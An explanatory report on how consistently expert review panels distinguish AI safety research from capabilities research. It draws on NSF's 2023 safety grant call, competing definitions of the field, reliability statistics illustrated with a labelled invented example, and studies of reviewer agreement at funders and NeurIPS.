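# How reliably expert panels can tell AI safety research from capabilities research

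## What panels are asked to judge and how their reliability is measured

AI safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while capabilities research mainly makes those systems better at tasks in general. A funder who wants to pay only for safety research has to tell the two apart before the work is done, and usually relies on a panel of experts who read and score proposals, with or without meeting to discuss them. This is difficult because much research does both. For example, a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do harm and more useful as a product.

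In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote a version of the distinction between safety and capabilities research into the rules of a grant programme. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for work on machine-learning systems whose builders can back claims of safety with rigorous evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among its concerns, contributed $5 million. The call ruled out projects whose benefits would come "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks. A project to make a medical scanner's software safer only by making it more accurate would therefore have been ineligible. The call also excluded projects that applied existing methods without addressing matters such as robustness and rare events, work on learning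 systems that did not also address their safety, and research on securing systems against adversaries.

An NSF programme officer reads each proposal, and usually three to ten outside experts do as well. They judge it on the two criteria that NSF applies to everything it funds, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). This programme added four more:

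- Components: a description of the learning parts of the system, with reasons why they suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language case for an end-to-end safety plan, and for why safety is critical to the system.
- Safety plan: the conditions under which the safety properties hold, and techniques for establishing how far the system has them.
- Validation: a plan to test those techniques by simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems.

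None of the six covers how far the work would advance capabilities. That question comes up only in the exclusion clause, as an unscored matter of scope. NSF ran the review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures could observe and read unsigned reviews.

NSF announced first awards of $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most concern machines that move or control something. A Princeton team would build a monitor that watches self-driving cars and home robots and steps in when needed; a Virginia team would test the software of autonomous vehicles against rare but realistic scenarios; Virginia Tech and Berkeley would prepare power systems for unexpected events. Two projects, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois, deal with generative AI. All 11 are plainly about safety, but their effect on capabilities is harder to judge. A group led from Michigan would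 address the lack of safety guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward), which is a major obstacle to using the technique, so success would also encourage wider use. Another project would let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles, an ability robot makers would want even apart from safety. NSF treats reviews as confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether any reviewer raised such points or how many proposals were rejected under the clause.

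Even people who cared about the clause disagreed about what it meant. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, said that the call excluded work with high "capabilities externalities", meaning large side benefits for capabilities. A commenter objected that the wording was much narrower and excluded only work that creates safety by removing incompetence, as measured by standard tests. On this reading, a project might still qualify if it improved a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and its circumstances) or produced tools or insights more useful for capabilities than for safety. The commenter is right, because the clause concerns how a project makes systems safer, and a project can use an approved method while greatly speeding up capabilities.

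### Sorting, forecasting and ranking

The announcement and the objection are really about different jobs, and a funder can ask a panel to do any of three.

Sorting by topic means deciding whether a proposal is about safety. All the evidence is in the proposal. A reviewer compares the planned work with a description of what the funder wants, which is mostly what NSF's clause calls for. Reviewers can still make mistakes, because applicants learn which words funders like and the description may be unclear about borderline cases. But two reviewers who disagree can at least discuss the same text.

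Forecasting effects means predicting how the project will affect safety and, separately, how it will affect capabilities. Both forecasts depend on results that nobody has yet, on who uses them, and on whether someone else would have found them a few months later anyway. A reviewer who sorts the topic perfectly may have no idea about any of this. The two forecasts also require different expertise. Someone who knows which safety problems matter may know little about what would help a company train a stronger model.

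To rank projects by differential safety value, which is how much a project advances safety relative to how much it advances general capabilities, a panel must forecast both effects and put them on a common scale. Neither effect has a natural unit. Suppose a panel gives one project 8 for safety and 4 for capabilities, and gives another 3 and 1. The first project ranks higher if the panel subtracts the capabilities score from the safety score (4 against 2), but the second ranks higher if the panel divides instead (3 against 2). Even perfect forecasts would not settle which method to use. Small forecast errors can also change the ranking. Under subtraction, the first project loses its lead if its safety score is one point lower and its capabilities score is one point higher.

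Much of the evidence about expert review concerns a fourth question, whether a proposal is good. A panel that is excellent at judging this could still be poor at answering all of the other three.

### By aim, by effect or by method

Sorting by topic is hard because people define AI safety differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that no consensus has emerged on what makes a topic AI safety, although funders already treat it as a field. They propose defining the field by its aim. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if its aim is "preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment", which includes work on harms as different as biased hiring software and engineered pandemics.

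Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this idea against two narrower ones that they find in the field's practice. The Catastrophic Conception limits safety research to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They argue that both exclude research that most people in the field would call central. Experiments on interpretability (working out how a model turns inputs into outputs) use present-day systems and have no special connection to catastrophe, and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power is not engineering. They also point out that two teams could run similar experiments and only one might describe them as preparation for dangerous future systems. A panel using the Catastrophic Conception would favour that team because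 of how it described its work.

They answer two objections to their own view. The first is that it counts so much research as AI safety that it becomes trivial. They reply that it still excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on AI that helps people flourish. The second is that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks and so leave the world less safe. They reply that work on these risks would only lose its automatic priority and would have to compete on how well it reduces harm. They also suspect that it would not do better than other work, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who raised the objection.

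Defining safety research by its aim also poses a problem for a funder worried about capabilities. A team may sincerely want to reduce harm but produce something that mostly makes models stronger, and the definition would still count its work as safety research. Defenders of sorting by aim say that motives are easier to judge than long-run effects because people usually state them, but a grant gives applicants a reason to claim the motives the funder wants. Some researchers mainly want to know how neural networks work, which is neither a safety aim nor a capabilities aim, though their results may matter a great deal for safety.

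Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) gives three reasons why it doesn't work to define safety research as whatever makes AI safer and capabilities research as whatever makes it more capable. One is that the effects of research are hard to predict, because great research often links fields in ways that become clear only along the way. Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives several examples from alignment, the large part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for catching a model's errors can also help produce better training data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, kept its theoretical work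 secret partly because it might advance capabilities.

Ngo's next reason is that researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while someone more optimistic will see the same papers as progress. His last reason is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to carry over to others. A panel that can only choose between alignment and capabilities will misclassify this work.

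The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous. According to one reply in *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research if the word covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company. The reply adds that it is a very small part, since faster chips and better programming tools advance capabilities without doing anything for alignment. Many cases like these are clear, but a safety fund is likely to receive few proposals for such work.

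Ngo proposes sorting research by method. He asks whether it targets a system's average performance or its worst behaviour, and whether it tries to make something work, describe how a system behaves, or understand the cognition behind the behaviour. Scaling, which means training ever larger models, is engineering aimed at average performance, and Ngo places it at the capabilities end. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, is at the opposite end because it deals with worst cases and cognition. Everything else lies between, and Ngo grants that the exact placing of each subfield is subjective. A later review of the post keeps the general idea but changes the criteria. The reviewer would ask whether research explains underlying mechanisms or only records patterns, and whether a method must never fail or may sometimes fail. The reviewer would also favour precise statements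 over vague ones, and research that helps us understand human preferences as well as AI.

A panel can apply such tests to a document more easily than it can foresee consequences, but the tests are proxies. They rely on a forecast, made once for a whole class of work, that research on cognition and worst cases helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Ngo has since grown more doubtful about the vocabulary. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) lists "alignment research" among concepts too vague or confused to support clear thinking about advanced AI.

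Some disagreement between reviewers reflects different definitions of AI safety research rather than error, and a funder could remove it by saying which definition applies. For example, a proposal to make image classifiers resist inputs doctored by an attacker falls under adversarial robustness, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini list among the topics that make up AI safety. Ngo puts adversarial robustness in the worst-case column but in the engineering row, some way from either end of his spectrum. NSF would probably have returned the proposal, because its call excluded work on security against adversaries. Three careful reviewers, each using one of these texts, could therefore answer yes, partly and no without misreading the proposal. People who count published safety papers have written further definitions.

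### Ten proposals and two reviewers

Suppose a funder has settled on a definition of safety research. Two reviewers read the same ten proposals, and each estimates the percentage probability that each proposal is safety research. An estimate of 50 or more counts as a vote to accept. All the data in the table are invented, including the correct answers in the last column.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Truly safety research? |
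|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | yes |
| B | 80 | 90 | yes |
| C | 70 | 40 | yes |
| D | 30 | 20 | yes |
| E | 80 | 90 | no |
| F | 70 | 70 | no |
| G | 60 | 70 | no |
| H | 20 | 30 | no |
| I | 20 | 10 | no |
| J | 10 | 10 | no |

Apart from the last column, which comes in later, the table shows that the two reviewers cast the same vote on nine of the ten proposals, all but C. That figure slightly overstates their reliability, because people who vote at random also agree some of the time. Reviewer 1 accepts six proposals and Reviewer 2 accepts five, and random votes at those rates would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

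Votes carry less information than scores, so studies of review more often use the scores. Scores vary because the proposals differ and because reviewers disagree about the same proposal. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between proposals. In this table, the variance between proposals is about 889 and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal is 80, so the ICC is 889 / (889 + 80), or 0.92. The ICC measures inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different reviewers score the same things. It is lowered by noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The two scores for a proposal differ by 10 points on average, ranging from 0 for F and J to 30 for C.

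An ICC depends on the set of proposals as much as on the reviewers. If the funder had first removed the four proposals with the lowest average scores (D, H, I and J), the ICC for the remaining six would have been only 0.50. The noise would have risen somewhat, from 80 to 108, but the ICC would have been lower mainly because the remaining proposals are much more alike. A panel can therefore be fairly reliable across all submissions even if its reliability among finalists is low.

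Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces noise. If one reviewer's scores have reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). NSF proposals usually get three to ten reviewers, so if *r* is 0.2, reliability ranges from 0.43 with three reviewers to 0.71 with ten.

Ranking projects by differential safety value involves subtracting a noisy capabilities score from a noisy safety score. Suppose a panel scores safety and capabilities effects with a reliability of 0.6 each, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.4 because strong teams tend to do well on both. If the spreads are equal and the errors independent, the difference between the scores has a reliability of (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.33. Subtraction cancels much of the information about a project's general strength, which both scores share,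 but keeps the errors from both. The reliability of the difference falls further as the correlation between the scores rises.

Comparing each reviewer's decisions with the last column gives their sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true safety proposals that a reviewer accepts. It is three out of four for Reviewer 1, who misses D, and two out of four for Reviewer 2, who misses C and D. Specificity is the share of the other proposals that a reviewer rejects. It is three out of six for both reviewers, who reject H, I and J but accept E, F and G. The base rate is the share of all proposals that truly belong to the class the funder wants, which here is 40 per cent. When true safety proposals are rarer, a reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity will have a larger share of mistakes among the proposals they accept. Of the six proposals that Reviewer 1 accepts here,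 three are safety research.

Bias is error that leans in one direction across many judgements. Reviewer 1's probabilities average 53 per cent and Reviewer 2's average 51, but only 40 per cent of the proposals qualify, so both reviewers are biased towards acceptance. Perhaps E, F and G are capabilities projects described in safety terms, and D is a safety project with a dull engineering title.

Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often their judgements turn out right. Reviewer 2's five highest figures average 80 per cent, so about four of those proposals should be safety research, but only two are. The five lowest average 22 per cent, and two of those are also safety research. Reviewer 2's vote is therefore no help to the funder in identifying safety research, despite the confidence Reviewer 2 expressed.

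Predictive validity is how well scores predict what the research later achieves. If the last column shows the projects' outcomes, Reviewer 1's scores correlate with them at 0.42 and Reviewer 2's at 0.17. The reviewers' scores correlate with each other at 0.91.

These two reviewers agree about nearly everything, but both are wrong about four proposals, D, E, F and G. Averaging their scores doesn't correct those mistakes, and adding eight reviewers with the same habits would only make the panel more confident in them. Strong agreement therefore doesn't establish that reviewers are accurate, but poor agreement is good evidence that their individual judgements are weak. If reviewers' errors are independent, as is usually assumed, the correlation between a reviewer's scores and the truth can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. An ICC of 0.2 for single reviewers limits that correlation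 to about 0.45.

A real funder has the first two columns of scores but not the third. It can fill in part of the third by following the projects it funded, which may eventually reveal the panel's mistakes on E, F and G. Proposal D was not funded, so unless the applicants find money elsewhere, nobody will learn that the panel missed it. This makes sensitivity by far the hardest of these quantities to measure.

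## How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders: the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society, the Kavli Trust and the Foundation Dam. Reviewers scored the applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent) between 2013 and 2024. The team excluded incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, leaving 89,284 reviews for the main analysis.

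One reviewer's score was a poor guide to another's. The ICC for a single review was 0.18 at Dam, 0.23 at the Research Council, 0.26 at Kavli and 0.29 at the Cancer Society. Even at the Cancer Society, differences between applications accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in scores. The four funders typically used three to five reviewers per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the common standard of 0.75 for good reliability. To reach 0.75, the Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application, Kavli 9, the Research Council 11 and Dam 14.

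The level of agreement between reviewers in Norway is not unusual. Correlations between reviewers at NIH (the US National Institutes of Health), NSF and European funders often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, according to the literature summary in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026).

### Why it takes so many reviewers

The figures of 8 to 14 reviewers come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which follows from a simple model of scoring. Suppose each score is the sum of two parts: a value that belongs to the proposal and is the same for every reviewer, and an error that belongs to one reviewer's reading of it. Call the variance of the values *V* and the variance of the errors *E*. The reliability of a single review is then

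*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*).

Now average the scores of *k* reviewers. The proposal's value stays the same, but independent errors partly cancel, and their variance shrinks to *E*/*k*. The reliability of the average is

*R* = *V* / (*V* + *E*/*k*).

If the total variance of a single score is set to 1, then *V* equals *r* and *E* equals 1 − *r*. Substituting these gives the formula in the form stated earlier, and solving it for *k* gives the number of reviewers that a funder needs for a chosen reliability:

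*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)).

If a single review has an ICC of 0.2, a panel needs (0.75 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.25), or 12, reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. Each additional reviewer helps less than the one before. Going from one reviewer to four raises reliability from 0.2 to 0.5, but adding four more raises it only to 0.67, and reaching 0.9 requires a total of 36.

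The formula assumes that reviewers err independently. A mistake that they all share counts as part of *V*, so adding reviewers doesn't remove it.

### Experts disagree slightly more

Some of the Norwegian funders sent applications to outside experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, as well as to general panel members. The experts disagreed more than the panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted in *Registered report protocol* (2025), before analysing the data, that they would agree more. On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the mean score for the same application, and the distance was 0.088 points (about 15 per cent) greater in expert reviews.

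The data can't show why specialists disagree more. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, and that funders may send them the most complex applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6 per cent less than those who didn't, so time and effort may improve agreement more than subject knowledge does. The effects of expertise and in-depth review are both small, and trials of reviewer training have so far found no clearly effective method.

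Expertise made little difference in an American study either. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) examined 725 biomedical applications, each scored independently by two reviewers. Pairs who rated themselves as highly expert agreed no more often than other pairs about which applications deserved funding, and their scores were slightly further apart. A safety fund that replaces generalists with alignment specialists might get more accurate judgements, but not necessarily more consistent ones.

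In a study from Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues report that stable differences between reviewers account for only 3.1 per cent of the variance in disagreement, where disagreement is how far a score lies from the mean for its application. Differences in strictness could still have a large effect on the scores themselves. If half of all reviewers always scored a point too high and the other half a point too low, every reviewer would tend to be about equally far from the mean, so the reviewers' share of the variance in disagreement would be close to zero.

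As a more direct check, the team adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove any general strictness or leniency. Disagreement fell by only 0.009 points, or about 1.5 per cent, so strictness does seem to matter little, although the 3.1 per cent figure alone couldn't have established this. Of the remaining variance in disagreement, 24.1 per cent arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others, 17.0 per cent came from differences between funders, and 55.2 per cent was unexplained. The funder share nearly vanished when the team left out Kavli, which had only 12 reviewers.

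Most disagreement, then, comes from how a particular reviewer judges a particular proposal. One reason is that reviewers weight the same criteria differently, so two who agree on every fact about a proposal could still score it differently. In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) asked reviewers for French hospital research programmes how they worked. Of 34 reviewers, 12 put originality first, 10 methodology and 4 feasibility, while others weighted all the criteria equally.

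### Sending the same work to a second panel

A funder normally sees only one panel's verdict. A few experiments have shown what happens when a second panel judges the same work.

The classic study is *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), by Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon. They took 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 unfunded in each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences then sent the proposals to new reviewers, following NSF's procedure for reviews by mail. The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by the original average scores and once by the new ones. About 25 per cent of the proposals fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two random rankings. The researchers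 concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on its merits and its applicant, and half on the luck of which reviewers it gets.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this far too dramatic. The new reviewers reversed no actual decisions, because NSF's programme directors also read the written comments and, in economics, consulted a panel that the experiment didn't reproduce. The experiment's even split between funded and unfunded proposals also doesn't match what programme directors face. Harnad's central objection was that the reversals add nothing to the correlations between the two sets of average scores, which were 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. At any correlation below 1, some proposals are bound to move between the top and bottom halves. He is right about this, since a correlation of 0.62 alone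 puts about 29 per cent of proposals in opposite halves if scores follow a normal distribution. He also argued that disagreement between scientists can be rational and useful, so calling it luck is misleading. But applicants don't choose which school of thought will review their proposal, so the result may still feel like luck to them.

The experiments closest to AI safety come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its reviewers judge finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans, but they belong to the field from which an AI safety fund would probably recruit. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20 per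 cent. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the outcome for the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent, so Cortes's prediction was nearly exact. The same results also meant that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted, which surprised people.

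The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, when the conference was receiving more than 9,000 submissions a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on 882 papers that two committees reviewed without knowing that another copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent; random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35 per cent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 51 per cent. The committees' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021.

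After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed some of the committees' senior members what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of replies they called the paper borderline, in 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits were not close. Sometimes one committee had found incorrect proofs or earlier work that the other missed, and on 24 papers both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The figures may slightly overstate the disagreement, because some authors answered criticism only for the copy that was doing better.

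Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found the least agreement, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. One of the researchers explains in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

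In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017), from the same group, measured agreement before and after reviewers met. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so the view each panel reached was unrelated to the views of the others. A funder watching one of these meetings could easily have mistaken the panel's agreement for reliability. Discussion made little difference at NeurIPS in 2021, where the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.58 before discussion and 0.59 after it.

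### Strong proposals only

The result of Pier and colleagues may understate how far reviewers agree. NIH had funded all 25 of their applications, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore comparing excellent proposals with good ones, and an ICC falls when the proposals are similar in quality.

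According to *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), Elena Erosheva and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers who study only submissions within a restricted range of quality will often get an intraclass correlation (ICC) of zero, even when reliability across all submissions is adequate. For 2,076 NIH proposals covering the full range of quality, they estimated a single-review ICC of 0.34.

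This effect can be large. With the ICC of 0.34, 34 per cent of the variance in scores lies between proposals and 66 per cent is noise. If quality is normally distributed and only the 18 per cent of proposals that are truly best are selected, about the share that NIH funded, the variance in quality within this group is only about a fifth of the original. With the same reviewers and the same noise, the ICC drops to about 0.10, which is hard to tell from zero in a sample of 25 proposals.

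In a milder case from the Norwegian data, Dam had the lowest ICC of the four funders, although its reviewers' scores were the closest together, at 0.54 points from the mean on average. Dam's scores varied little from one application to the next, so small disagreements between reviewers made up a large share of the variation.

This explains the low figures, but they are still a problem for a funder that can afford only some of the good proposals. Such a funder needs the panel to rank the good proposals as well as separate them from the bad ones.

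### An apparent exception in the European Union

Some reviewers seem to agree very well. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which pays for research fellowships and training. Three raters scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100 and then met to agree on a final score. Before the meeting, a rater's score typically differed from the proposal's average by 5.4 points. Raters differed seriously on only 14 per cent of the proposals, and the intraclass correlation was 0.67. The final scores correlated at 0.96 with the average of the separate ones, and Pina and colleagues concluded that the programme could safely skip many of the meetings.

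Reviewers typically disagreed by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The proposals' final scores averaged 80, with a standard deviation of 11, so the typical disagreement was about half as large as the typical difference between proposals.

The ICC of 0.67 also isn't comparable with the figures for single reviews, because it almost certainly describes the average of three raters. Pina and colleagues give the correlations between all the scores for separate criteria, such as scientific quality and impact. Two raters' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If the criteria have equal weight, the full set of correlations implies that two raters' total scores correlate at about 0.39. Putting 0.39 into the Spearman–Brown formula with three raters gives 0.66, almost exactly the published ICC. The Marie Curie raters therefore agreed more than the Norwegian ones, but not by much.

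The same step makes the repeated-panel experiments comparable with the rest. The correlation between the average scores of two equally large panels is the reliability of one panel's average, *R*. Solving the formula for the reliability of a single review gives *r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), where *k* is the number of reviewers on each panel. The table assumes three reviewers for each NeurIPS committee and about three and a half for each NSF panel.

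| Study | Work judged | Published agreement | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 Norwegian applications | ICC of 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Gallo and colleagues | 725 US biomedical applications | ICC of 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 NIH proposals | ICC of 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Cole, Cole and Simon | 150 NSF proposals | correlation of 0.60 to 0.66 between panels | 0.30 to 0.36 |
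| Cortes and Lawrence | 166 NeurIPS papers, 2014 | correlation of 0.55 between committees | 0.29 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 NeurIPS papers, 2021 | correlation of 0.58 between committees, before discussion | 0.31 |
| Pina and colleagues | 24,897 Marie Curie proposals | ICC of 0.67, probably for three raters | about 0.4 |
| Pier and colleagues | 25 NIH applications, all funded | none | about 0 |

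Apart from the study that used only funded applications, every figure lies between about 0.2 and 0.4. The studies cover several decades and countries, and fields from economics to machine learning. Much of the apparent conflict between them arises because some figures are for single reviews and others are for panel averages.

Cortes and Lawrence give a more favourable estimate for 2014. They fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores and found that, after adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness, half of the variation reflects qualities of the paper on which reviewers agree and half reflects one reviewer's opinion. They say this fits the correlation of 0.55 between the committees, but it doesn't. With that split, the scores of two single reviewers should correlate at 0.5 and averages of three reviewers at 0.75, which is well above 0.55 even after allowing for the margin of error.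 One possible reason for the gap is that members of the same committee read and discussed each other's reviews, which would pull their scores together. Carnes and Pier saw scores converge in this way in their NIH panels.

### Weak proposals and the best ones

Reviewers are often said to recognise bad proposals more easily than the best ones. Gallo and colleagues tested this by counting an application as fundable if its average score put it in the top 15 per cent. The two reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had an 85 per cent chance of being rejected by the other, while a paper that one accepted had only a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other.

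Much of this contrast follows from the high rejection rate. If two committees each rejected 77 per cent of papers at random, the second would, on average, reject 77 per cent of the papers the first rejected and accept only 23 per cent of those the first accepted. The real NeurIPS committees confirmed 85 per cent of each other's rejections and 49 per cent of each other's acceptances, both about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That fraction is the kappa of 0.34, and by this measure the committees agreed equally well on acceptances and rejections.

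Reviewers' scores actually differ more for weak proposals than for strong ones. In the study by Gallo and colleagues, the two reviewers' scores were about 1 point apart for weaker applications and about 0.6 for the top ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Marie Curie raters also disagreed more about proposals with low scores. This is partly because scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Reviewers can agree that a proposal should be rejected while disagreeing widely about how bad it is.

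There is better evidence that panels struggle to agree on the very best papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated how agreement between two NeurIPS committees would have changed if the conference had been more selective. At the actual acceptance rate of about 23 per cent, the committees disagreed 35 per cent less often than chance would predict. That figure would have fallen to 25 per cent if the conference had accepted only 16 per cent of papers, and to 8 per cent if it had accepted only those marked for talks or special attention, about 3 per cent of the total. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for this top group and had just 3 in common. Any imperfect scoring system loses some agreement as the cut-off gets stricter, and the committees chose the top group partly for its interest to a broad audience. Even so, agreement would have been much worse if NeurIPS had accepted fewer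 papers, and hardly better if it had accepted more.

When the acceptance rate is low, a larger share of the selected proposals are also mistakes. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, calculated how often a panel with a given ICC would select the wrong proposals. They estimate that when NIH funds the 18 per cent of proposals with the best scores, about 40 per cent of those funded are not truly among the best 18 per cent. This assumes that reviewers' scores are noisy but measure the right thing, so the real error could be larger.

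### Would a yes-or-no label do better?

A safety fund could ask its panel only whether a proposal counts as safety research, instead of asking it to score quality. That would remove several causes of disagreement, because reviewers wouldn't have to weigh originality against feasibility or decide how many weaknesses make a proposal merely "fair". If the fund also defined safety research precisely and received many clear cases on both sides, the proposals would differ greatly on the one thing being judged, and agreement could be well above anything in the table.

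A yes-or-no answer isn't necessarily more reliable than a score on a scale. Forcing a scale into two categories discards information, so two reviewers who differ slightly about a borderline case can give opposite answers. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis by Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel of 48 studies of journal reviewing, which found an average ICC of 0.34 but an average kappa of 0.17. Kappa can be lower even if reviewers are no worse at judging categories. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at 0.34 and both are split at the median, the kappa is 0.22.

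At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers agreed less on whether a paper needed ethics review than on the broader question of whether to accept it. They could apply the ethics label by ticking a box, and the form listed concerns that might justify this, such as discrimination, privacy and inappropriate applications. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This gives a kappa of about 0.11, compared with 0.34 for the decision to accept or reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on ethics flags to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

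The comparison is limited because ethics flags were rare, so the estimate rests on a few dozen papers, and because flagging was a side task for people who were mainly judging quality. At a safety fund, applying the label would be a main task, and presumably far more than 3 per cent of the proposals would qualify. The few experiments with AI safety researchers as judges are more direct evidence. But a safety panel would also be uncertain about where the boundary lies, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Ngo and NSF would classify the same work on adversarial robustness in three different ways. If the label also requires a forecast, such as whether a project will help capabilities more than safety, reviewers would face most of the difficulties of scoring quality as well as uncertainty about the boundary.

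Reviewers may not judge safety separately even if the form asks for a separate safety score. In the Marie Curie data, the scores that one rater gave a proposal on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, about twice as strongly as two raters' scores on the same criterion. Pina and colleagues found three patterns underlying the scores, one for each rater. If raters had judged each criterion separately, there would have been one pattern for each criterion. Raters seemed to form a general opinion of a proposal and score every criterion to match. If the same happens at a safety fund, reviewers will tend to call the proposals they like safe and the ones they dislike risky. The fund could check by having several reviewers score quality and safety separately, then testing whether each reviewer's safety scores correlate more strongly with the other reviewers' safety scores than with their own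 quality scores.

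## Experiments on reviewer bias

Adding reviewers averages out their independent errors but not a bias that they share. If every reviewer overrates a certain kind of proposal by *b* points, and their independent errors have variance *E*, the average score of *k* reviewers for such a proposal has a mean squared error of

*b*² + *E*/*k*.

If the shared bias is 1 point on a ten-point scale and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a single reviewer is typically off by 2.0 points and the average of a panel of four by 1.3. A panel of fourteen is still off by 1.1 points, and a panel of a hundred by 1.0.

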